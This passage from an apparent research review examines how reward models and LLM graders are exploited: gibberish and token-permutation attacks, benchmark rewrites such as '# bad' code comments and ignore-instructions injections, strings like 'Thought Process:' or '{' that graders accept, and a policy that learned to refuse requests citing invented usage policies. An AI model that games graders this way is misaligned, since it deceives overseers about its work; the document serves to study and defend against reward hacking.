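The controls don't show that finding the exploits required reinforcement learning. They tried only eight random texts per prompt, while the trained attacker had about 800,000 scored responses to learn from. A fairer comparison would give random search the same number of queries and keep the highest-scoring strings. Kwa and colleagues came closer to that scale when they scored 30,000 random sequences, though they used a different reward model and had a different purpose.

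Allowing eight tries per prompt raised the success rate of the permutation attack on the Qwen-based model only from 92.9% to 94%, because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts. The attack's scores varied little between tries on the same prompt, with the lowest of the eight averaging 14.04 and the highest 15.49. GPT-5's scores varied much more. One printed reference scored 14.38 and another 18.50, against a mean of 8.12. The failures probably fell on prompts where GPT-5's answer scored unusually high. If so, the attack failed on the remaining 6% of prompts more because the references scored high than because the reward model was resistant to gibberish.

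The first version of the paper reported 98.0% for identity mapping on the Llama-based model, but described it as a share of prompts in the abstract and a share of responses under the results table. The revision states the unit and reports 97.6%. The difference is trivial here because the attack is so consistent, but with a less consistent attack the two shares could differ widely.

Rates this close to 100% are also poor for ranking reward models. The top-ranked model did worse than its sibling under permutation and about the same under identity mapping, but the two had different references, and in the identity runs they also faced different attacking policies. The number of queries an attacker needs before half its responses succeed would separate the models better. Tamber and colleagues similarly compared the average number of steps to success for their editing attacks, where most success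 rates were high.

### The last 256 tokens

The policy could write at most 2,048 tokens per response. Zhang and colleagues truncated the identity-mapping responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the truncated versions on the Llama-based model. The shortest versions had negative mean scores, and longer ones had modest positive means. At 1,792 tokens the mean was about 7, well below the reference mean of 17.48. Adding the last 256 tokens raised it above 30.

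A tester who replayed these attacks with a cap of 1,792 tokens would therefore see them fail on average, and might conclude that the reward model was robust. The attack budget should include the maximum length as well as the number of queries. Tamber and colleagues give the same warning about search steps, because their models looked misleadingly strong when the budget was small.

The truncation test does not rule out a successful attack within 1,792 tokens. Training rewarded only the score of the whole response, so the policy was not trained to make its first 1,792 tokens succeed on their own. An attacker trained under the shorter cap might find strings that do. For comparison, Tiwari and colleagues tripled a small grader's score with a 100-token string.

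It is also unclear whether length itself matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned patterns require a sufficiently long sequence, but cutting a response short also removes its ending, and the score may depend on that ending instead. Deleting 256 tokens from the beginning or the middle would help distinguish these explanations.

At the other extreme, a very tight cap on length makes a complete search possible. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes scoring every possible one-token response with ten reward models. Such a search can't miss a one-token exploit, but it is hard to extend to longer responses because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows about 16 billion two-token responses.

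### Should gibberish count?

Researchers who attack image classifiers had this argument years earlier. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone studying a set of rules for attackers in a security context must give at least one realistic situation that motivates it. A reward model's usual attacker is the policy in training, and the dispute is over whether such a policy would ever write the text TOMPA finds.

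The best evidence that it wouldn't comes from training runs without the scrambling. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also used GRPO, with the same learning rate, eight samples per prompt, a 2,048-token cap and no KL penalty. Their Llama policy learned an exploit in plain English. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declared its own refusal appropriate. These responses won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge. A test made only of gibberish would miss this exploit. The comparison with TOMPA is imperfect because Liu and Yu's policy trained against a language model that reasons before scoring. Training against the same Skywork model with and without the scrambling would provide better evidence.

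The rarity of such text supports the same conclusion. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, an ordinary policy wrote any of 14 known exploit patterns, including gibberish, only five times in 76,800 responses, and none of the patterns became common during training. The usual KL penalty should make such text rarer still. The optimized string that Kwa and colleagues found added about 10 nats of KL divergence per token. At that rate, a policy that always wrote a 2,048-token string would be more than 20,000 nats from its starting point, while best-of-60,000 sampling moves it about 10 nats.

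That estimate is too high for text as repetitive as TOMPA's outputs. A language model that has seen a phrase several times expects to see it again, so later repetitions add little to the KL divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed how a policy can exploit this. Their policy played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a KL limit of 20 nats for a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies earned a middling but reliable reward. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats, and later ones added almost nothing. Silences were no rarer in longer conversations with the same limit. A KL penalty therefore discourages odd behaviour less than its size per token suggests. But a particular string of code fragments is harder to find by chance than silence,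 and a policy has to find it before it can repeat it. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it hadn't improved their results, so some developers will train without it.

The best experimental argument for counting unnatural text comes from protecting reward models against it. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models to resist a mixture of character edits, gradient-chosen token swaps, small disturbances to the model's internal representation of the text, and inserted sentences. In ordinary policy training with a KL penalty, policies trained on these reward models tended to drift less from their starting point than policies trained on an unprotected one. With the heavier penalty and medium-strength protection, a language-model judge preferred responses from the protected model's policy in 46.1% of comparisons and those from the unprotected model's policy in 39.9%. Weakness to text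 that no policy would write thus seems to share some causes with weakness to text that policies do write. The benefit is modest, though, and can't be credited entirely to the unnatural edits, because the mixture also included readable sentences.

The evidence is mixed on whether training drives policies towards unreadable text. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that several models trained by reinforcement learning often mixed nonsense into their reasoning but then gave coherent final answers. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* reran the test through another provider and found far less nonsense. Even the original finding gives little reason to expect gibberish in final answers, the part a reward model usually scores.

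A developer could also try to filter out gibberish. The detectors in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* include one that checks a response against a list of 10,316 words, and together they flagged none of 12,500 genuine mathematics solutions. Open-ended chat in many languages would be harder to filter, and an attacker trained against both the reward model and the filter might get past both. Removing reserved tokens, which ordinary writing never contains, would disrupt the identity-mapping attack, whose printed example repeats one of them many times. It would probably affect the permutation attack less, because that attack's example is mostly programming names and foreign words.

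Whether TOMPA's success rate applies depends on who can send text to the reward model. If outsiders can, as when a developer uses it to select training data from public submissions, they can paste in any string they like, and the rate applies directly. However, the paper's first version fed the scrambled token numbers straight into the reward model, which an outsider couldn't do, whereas the revision describes the reward model as scoring the scrambled text. If only a policy in training can reach the reward model, the runs by Liu and colleagues are a better guide to what will go wrong, and counting gibberish in the same success rate would make that rate harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues label their optimized token strings a worst-case bound and report attacks in natural text separately.

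## RewardHackBench and reWordBench: scoring every reward model on the same list of exploits

Adv-RM, TOMPA and the policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained each searched for weaknesses in a particular reward model. RewardHackBench and reWordBench are instead fixed sets of exploits. RewardHackBench pairs good answers with flawed ones. reWordBench changes the wording or format of pairs from an existing benchmark in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better.

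### Thirteen patterns of flawed answer

RewardHackBench contains 1,203 pairs in 13 patterns. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built 784 of these themselves, covering law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the questions and good answers, working from examples written by language models and from existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students under attorney supervision accepted, corrected or rejected each pair, so the gold labels have had legal review. In one pair, a tenant who has withheld rent over mould and poor heating asks how to fight an eviction. The flawed answer gives much the same advice as the good one but cites an invented court case.

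The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, a test of whether language models can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which introduced LLMBar, reports that pairs of experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80. Liu and colleagues give no agreement rate for the legal pairs, so some apparent errors on those may be cases where lawyers would disagree. LLMBar's builders also filtered its adversarial part against ChatGPT to make it harder for judges based on that model. Using those pairs on other reward models therefore tests whether an attack on one judge transfers to others.

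The benchmark score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the good answer higher, and a tie counts against the model. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would get 0%, while one that scored at random would get about 50%. Ties can occur when two answers are nearly identical and scores are coarse. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, scores between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart. Near-ties are desirable in one subset of RewardBench 2, where prompts have several right answers. There, Malik and colleagues give credit when the score gaps among the right answers are smaller than the gap between right and wrong ones.

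Subtracting the score from 100% gives an attack success rate under a rule like Adv-RM's standard one, since the flawed answer only has to be worse than the good one. Sometimes it is barely worse, as in legalese padding, where the flawed answer reaches the same legal conclusion in heavier jargon. Scoring it above the good answer is a ranking error, but the flawed answer isn't poor enough to be an exploit.

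Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs and kept the rest to develop their repair. The averages ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Flaw | GRM 3B | RM-Mistral 7B | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | 43.5% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 98.4% |
| Part of a legal test omitted | 67.1% | 58.6% | 68.6% | 61.4% |
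| Burden of proof reversed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hedges removed | 21.4% | 57.1% | 62.9% | 77.1% |
| Answer to a similar but different prompt | 85.8% | 44.8% | 90.3% | 64.9% |
| Average over all 967 pairs | 74.2% | 71.0% | 84.1% | 79.9% |

GRM and RM-Mistral have similar averages but nearly opposite weaknesses. GRM usually scores the good answer higher when the flawed one addresses the wrong prompt, but it did so in only 15 of 70 pairs when the flawed one had dropped words such as "likely" and "generally". Reward models commonly penalize hedging. When Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to questions of fact, reasoning and mathematics, the accuracy of five other reward models, one of them also in the RewardHackBench test, fell by an average of 22.6%.

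The averages also depend on how many pairs each pattern has. In Liu and colleagues' results, InternLM2 20B does better than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on six patterns, worse on five and the same on two, although they write that it does worse on most. Its average is lower mainly because it does badly on answers to the wrong prompt, which make up 23% of the test. If every pattern had equal weight, Skywork's lead would shrink from 4.1 points to 1.5.

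One pattern, LLMBar's 100 naturally occurring flaws, no longer separates the models. All eight score between 88% and 95%, and experts agreed on only 90% of the sampled pairs of this type.

### Rewriting a benchmark that reward models already pass

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the prompts and answers in the original RewardBench, where leading reward models reach 95% accuracy or more, and measures how far accuracy falls. It keeps RewardBench's gold labels, assuming that the better answer is still better after a rewrite.

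That assumption is safest for rewrites made from templates, such as adding quotation marks. Other rewrites imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors and text converted to speech and back. For three of the noisier rewrites, Wu and colleagues required a minimum similarity to the original, and in the published version they say they also checked the rewritten texts by hand. Some meaning still gets lost, as when the speech conversion turned the answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", so part of that drop may reflect worse answers.

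Three of the reward models also appear in the RewardHackBench test. Their accuracy before and after some of the rewrites was:

| Rewrite | GRM 3B | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and answers | 92% → 92% | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% |
| Paraphrase | 90% → 76% | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Formats of right and wrong mathematical answers swapped | 93% → 80% | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
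| Good answer placed above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 92% → 64% | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% |
| Role-play jailbreak added to a harmful request | 91% → 90% | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% |
| "# bad" on each line of the better code, "# good" on the worse | 96% → 10% | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |

The code comments do the most damage, and a policy could easily use this exploit because it only has to praise its own work. The format swap reveals a flaw in RewardBench. Every right answer to its mathematics problems appeared in a LaTeX box and every wrong one under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could do well by recognizing the box. Skywork's fall from 95% to 73% suggests that it relied partly on this difference in format.

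Graders that choose between two answers, instead of giving each a score, had similar problems. The accuracy of one with 70 billion parameters fell from 91% to 8% under the role-play jailbreak. Of the seven scalar reward models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

reWordBench reports accuracy before and after each rewrite, which provides a baseline error rate. GRM already ordered 4% of the code pairs wrongly before comments were added, so only the increase in its error rate from 4% to 90% is due to the rewrite. Some rewrites raised accuracy. QRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, rose from 70% to 91% accuracy on code when every line of both answers ended in "# bad", so some of its original errors must also have depended on surface form.

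Wu and colleagues designed all the transformations without targeting any particular reward model, and they expect attacks learned against a specific model to cause larger drops.

### The case for a shared list

The main advantage of a fixed set is that every reward model faces the same test. When a trained attacker has a low success rate, the reward model may be robust, or the search may have gone badly, as it did when Tiwari and colleagues' gradient attack failed on the Qwen grader. With a fixed set, a reward model can't look better because its attacker had an unlucky run. A failure on the list is a definite finding, but exploits that aren't on the list remain untested.

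Fixed sets also make careful gold labels practical. Lawyers had to review the RewardHackBench pairs only once, and anyone can reuse their work. An adaptive attack produces new answers for each target, and someone has to judge them, with the risk of judging errors seen in the Adv-RM tests. Running a fixed set also takes little compute. The 967 test pairs require 1,934 scores, while TOMPA's attacker used about 800,000 for one reward model.

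Later researchers can repeat a fixed test exactly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reused reWordBench's transformations to compare three ways of training reward models, on base models from the Gemma and Qwen families. If a separate attacker had been trained against each reward model, differences between the methods' results could have come from differences between the attackers.

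Developers can use the breakdown by pattern to see what to repair, and it may also predict training results better than the average does. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites research in which pessimistic evaluations were more informative about the resulting policies than average performance. Ranking the eight reward models by their worst pattern moves GRM from fourth place to last. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, whose lowest score is 60.9%, loses first place to a newer 3-billion-parameter one, whose lowest is 65.7%. However, the 8-billion-parameter model's lowest score is for legalese padding, so the usefulness of a ranking by worst pattern depends on which patterns are on the list.

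### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For an answer $y$ with a human rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, they minimized the average of

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha=10$. The first term fits the rating, and the second penalizes any gap between the two scores. The benefit extended to rewrites that weren't paraphrases. On ordinary chat prompts, the average drop under all other transformations fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points.

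Comparing drops in accuracy overstates how much the repair helps, because the repaired model is less accurate to begin with. On RewardBench's harder chat prompts, the repair reduced the drop from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs from 70.6% to 66.4% and raised accuracy on the rewritten ones only from 54.1% to 57.7%. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety prompts, the repaired model was less accurate than the standard one even after the rewrites (73.1% against 75.3%).

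Wu and colleagues also used the repaired model in best-of-64 sampling and to select answers for further training. The resulting answers won up to 59% of comparisons against those selected by the standard model, with Llama-3-70B as judge. This tests the repaired model under only a mild search, with no attacker looking for its errors.

### HARVE: editing the scoring layer

Liu and colleagues' repair, HARVE, involves no training. A scalar reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers $h$, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, $w\cdot h$. HARVE changes only the weights $w$, in four steps:

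1. Pick the three or four legal patterns on which the reward model does worst in the training pairs.
2. For each pattern, take the pairs in which the flawed answer outscored the good one.
3. Subtract the good answer's $h$ from the flawed answer's, average over those pairs, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $v$ that points from good answers to flawed ones.
4. Reduce the part of $w$ that lies along these directions.

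If $P$ is the projection onto the space spanned by all the directions, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad w_{\text{new}}\cdot v=(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot v.$$

In a simplified example, $h$ contains two numbers, one for correctness and one for a confident tone. The good answer has $h$ = (2, 0), the flawed one has $h$ = (1, 1), and the original weights are 2 and 3.

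| Strength $\alpha$ | Weight on correctness | Weight on tone | Good answer's score | Flawed answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.25 | 2.625 | 2.375 | 5.25 | 5 |

At $\alpha=1$, the good and flawed answers in the pairs that fooled the reward model get equal scores on average. A larger $\alpha$ gives the good answers higher average scores. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, so every repaired model penalizes the directions it used to reward. For hedge stripping, the repaired model could end up rewarding needless hedges. Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal with length. Several recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, penalize correct answers for being long.

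HARVE improved scores on the patterns it targeted. The results table implies an average gain of 24 points on test pairs, though the text gives 21.1. Each direction came from only about nine pairs on average, and some came from just three.

Liu and colleagues also tested patterns left out of the repair, where scores rose by only about one point on average. They write that these scores rose for all eight reward models, but their table shows small falls for three. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with general preference data, raised scores on the left-out patterns by about two points, although its training data included examples of some of them. On the LLMBar pairs, which neither method had used, HARVE raised scores on pairs with answers to the wrong prompt by 5.7 points on average and lowered scores on pairs with polished but flawed answers by 1.1.

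HARVE also raised most models' accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark that tests whether style outweighs substance. Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench results into account when choosing $\alpha$, which weakens the improvement as evidence of generalization.

Such edits also may not fix every kind of flaw. Fein and colleagues removed directions in a similar way and reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position, but not sycophancy or a preference for particular models' writing styles. HARVE's gains in the category labelled sycophantic don't contradict this, since that category includes stripped hedges and unhelpful disclaimers.

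Liu and colleagues did not fit an attacker to the repaired models. They acknowledge that they did not use the models in policy training or best-of-N sampling either, so the results show only that the models do better on prepared pairs.

The closest test so far is in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. The method edits the same layer but chooses which habits to correct for each new dataset. They trained two policies with GRPO, each once against the original RM-Mistral and once against an edited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers. One policy's verbosity rating rose from 0.53 to 0.74 with the original reward model but only to 0.58 with the edited one. Its quality rating, out of 10, rose from 4.24 to 4.29 with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. The other policy's quality also rose, to almost the same level with both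 reward models. The edit thus limited a known habit during ordinary training. But quality didn't decline even with the original reward model, so the training was too mild to show whether the edited one is harder to exploit.

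## Short strings that graders accept, and which of them training finds

RewardHackBench and reWordBench test reward models that output a score. Many developers instead ask a language model to compare each response with a reference answer and reply YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Some of these graders accept a single colon as a correct solution. Testing a fixed list of short strings can reveal such errors, but a policy can exploit only the strings it writes. To predict which error a policy will exploit first, a tester needs to know how often the policy writes each string and how often the grader accepts it.

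### Answers with almost nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run failed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as its grader, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, the policy's whole answer was "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time. The grader marked about 90% of the policy's answers correct.

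They then gave ten strings to 12 graders as answers to five sets of questions. Four of the strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers such as "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of them answers any question, so every YES is an error. A grader's false-positive rate for a string is the share of questions on which it accepts that string, which is also an attack success rate with one try per prompt. The table lists these rates beside accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary right and wrong answers.

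| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate, one string on one question set | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

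Llama 3 70B and Claude 4 Sonnet have similar accuracy, but Llama accepts the strings more than six times as often. Average acceptance rates also depend heavily on which strings are tested. General-Verifier, a model trained for grading, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems and "Solution" on 0.1%.

Larger graders were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the false-positive rate was low at 7 and 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut the average rate for Qwen2.5 72B from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, though only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. Having the grader reason first and taking the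 majority of five verdicts raised the grade-school rate from 87.6% to 95.5%.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Yuzhen Huang, Weihao Zeng and colleagues tried 13 kinds of string on 471 mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5 72B accepted them only 1.2% of the time on average. Both the strings and the prompt differed. The prompt for untrained graders left out the question and told them to reject nonsensical answers, which probably explains much of the gap. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

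Some newer graders still have the weakness. For *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested 14 strings on the same 471 problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems and no other string on more than 3.2%. The ten strings that Zhao and colleagues used don't include "{", so their list might have made this grader look nearly safe. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 strings on more than 1.5% of the problems.

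### A grader retrained on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues also trained a more resistant grader, Master-RM. They started with 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5 72B had already graded. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence, which usually outlines the approach without carrying out any of it. They labelled these sentences NO, added them to the original data and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training data contained none of the ten test strings.

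The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted the strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at most. Its VerifyBench accuracy was 94.5%, so it had not simply learned to output NO for every answer.

The added first sentences account for only part of the improvement. Another team had already fine-tuned the same base model on the original 160,000 examples alone, and that grader's average false-positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary grading data, perhaps helped by a different prompt. The added sentences mattered more for the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

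The ten strings are also a weak test of the result. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for sentences similar to their English strings, and one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on 50.0% of grade-school problems. They reported this search only for GPT-4o, not for Master-RM. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, point out that nobody had tested this repair during policy training.

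The survey also covers a repair that another team tested in policy training. The team searched for strings that its graders accepted and fine-tuned the graders to reject them. The average number of wrongly rewarded responses during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed before collapsed again. But a new search still found strings that the repaired graders accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

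### A grader that failed the test and survived training

During training, Huang, Zeng and colleagues graded each answer with a rule-based checker, then had a language model review the answers it rejected. For the language model, they tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, both as released and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. Precision in the table is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts.

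| | As released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 68% | 73% |
| Recall | 49% | 62% |
| Accepts near-empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Accepts gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Average over all 13 kinds of string | 12.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy exploited it in training | No | Yes, from about step 450 |

The policy exploited the more accurate grader, mainly with single symbols such as "{" and long gibberish. The released version had accepted gibberish twice as often and symbols nearly as often, but the same policy never exploited it.

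Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the released version. Weakness alone can't explain this, because a policy of the same size and training found the exploits in the fine-tuned version. Acceptance rates may also vary widely among strings of the same kind, which an average would not show. Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that the fine-tuned grader accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the released one on 13%.

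A third grader, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without written reasoning. It accepted the strings 0.4% of the time on average, and in training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from GPT-4o. Huang, Zeng and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate. For graders with high false-positive rates, though, the list of strings didn't predict which ones a policy would exploit.

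### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin's answer is to measure the policy as well as the grader. Propensity is the share of the policy's responses that follow a given pattern before training against the grader begins. Exposure is propensity multiplied by the grader's false-positive rate for that pattern:

$$\text{exposure}=\text{propensity}\times\text{false-positive rate}.$$

In their runs, the policy wrote 256 responses per training step, so multiplying the exposure by 256 gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step at the start of training.

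One starting policy wrote "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct" or something like it in 2.13% of its responses. The grader accepted that string on 61% of problems, so at 256 responses per step it produced about 3.3 rewarded responses per step. The policy also claimed, without showing any work, that theorems could prove its answer. The grader accepted that claim on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of responses, so it produced about 1.4 rewarded responses per step. In training, the policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" string first, although a tester who looked only at the grader's acceptance rates would have worried most about the theorem claim.

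### Seeding the patterns

Ordinary policies write these patterns too rarely for a short experiment. The starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the 14 patterns only 19 times in total in 174,760 responses. Even if a grader accepted all of them, it would wrongly reward an average of fewer than 0.03 responses per training step.

Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the policy's propensity to produce each pattern by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploit strings. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern replaced 0.3% of the answers in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. Because a grader's false-positive rate for a pattern was the same across versions while the policy's propensity varied, this design separates the two factors. The two might otherwise be correlated, if graders tend to accept the formats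 that policies favour.

They trained the policies against seven graders in 36 main runs:

- 24 runs combined four graders, three versions of the policy, and either easy or hard prompts.
- Nine runs tested three further graders on hard prompts.
- Three control runs used policies with no seeded strings.

Each run lasted 300 steps, with the grader's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. Before training, Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposure scores and estimated each propensity from 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number one run produces. They counted exploits by the rule described earlier, which requires a sustained rise of at least five percentage points.

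### Which pattern came first

At least one pattern met this definition in 12 of the 36 runs. In each of those 12, the first pattern to meet it had the highest exposure (false-positive rate times propensity) of the 14. It also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had the highest value on neither factor.

Lyu and colleagues also used AUROC to test whether the scores separate exploited from unexploited patterns across runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over the 24 runs with the first four graders, exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937 and propensity 0.847. The grader's ordinary accuracy had an AUROC of 0.379, which is worse than chance.

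The gap between 0.974 and 0.937 looks small because policies exploited only nine of the 336 combinations of run and pattern. Many of the rest involve strings that the grader almost never accepts, which the false-positive rate alone can rule out. Exposure is most useful for choosing among the several strings that a weak grader does accept. There, exposure was right 12 times and the false-positive rate was right six times. Those 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent trials.

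A second test avoided the crowd of 14 seeded patterns. Lyu and colleagues seeded only two at a time, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. They ran each pairing twice. These are the first runs of each:

| Grader | Seeded pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewarded per step | Became an exploit |
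|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | "Advanced algorithms" claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Claim of proof by theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of proof by theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

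In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure appeared first. The team trained only policies whose highest exposure was at least 2.5 rewarded responses per step, so these runs test which pattern appears first but provide little evidence about whether exploitation will occur at all.

Exposure also roughly predicted when a pattern took hold. In the main runs, the step at which the first pattern took hold was about 280 divided by the expected rewards per step, so a pattern with twice the exposure took hold in about half as many steps. Exploitation in the two-pattern runs came somewhat earlier than this rule predicts, but within the range Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

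The same experiment may explain the earlier puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained identical policies against the two graders that Huang, Zeng and colleagues had compared. On hard prompts, the policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs. They exploited the released version in one run, which was the only one where its peak exposure passed the level at which exploitation had begun elsewhere. This explanation is plausible but indirect, because nobody measured how often the original 7-billion-parameter policy wrote "{" before training.

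### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation happened only on hard prompts, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, no exploit pattern became established in any of the 12 runs. The graders accepted 14.7% of the exploit strings on both kinds of prompt, so they were no stricter on the easy ones.

The difference comes from how GRPO scores each response against its group: it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight where the grader accepts a share $q$ of the responses, each accepted response gets the advantage

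$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If an exploit is the only one of the eight responses that the grader accepts, its advantage is 2.47. The advantage falls to 0.54 if the grader also accepts five correct answers, and to zero if it accepts all eight responses. On hard prompts, often none of the other responses is correct. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard prompts as on easy ones.

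Rejections count too. Suppose the grader accepts a string with probability $f$. Before the division by the standard deviation, the string earns $1-q$ when accepted and $-q$ when rejected, so its average is

$$f(1-q)-(1-f)q=f-q.$$

A string therefore becomes more common during training only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's responses in general. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable graders accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The "advanced algorithms" string, accepted 61% of the time, would quickly become more common on hard prompts but would stay level or become less common on easy ones. Even a string accepted 90% of the time would gain about a third as much per response on easy prompts as on hard ones.

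Replacing the false-positive rate in the exposure formula with this average advantage raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by lowering the scores of patterns on easy prompts. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a secondary analysis. Their hard and easy prompts came from different mixtures of sources, and they didn't train on single-source sets, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, a tester who trained only on easy prompts would have reported no exploitation of any of these graders.

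Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, arrived at nearly the same condition from a much smaller experiment. They trained a tiny transformer on single-digit multiplication, where they could compute the probability of every answer. Their checker accepted the same number of wrong answers per problem throughout, but they varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5% during training. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, that share ended at 16.0% on average. In their approximate analysis, a wrong answer spreads if the share of problems on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate, which corresponds to $f>q$.

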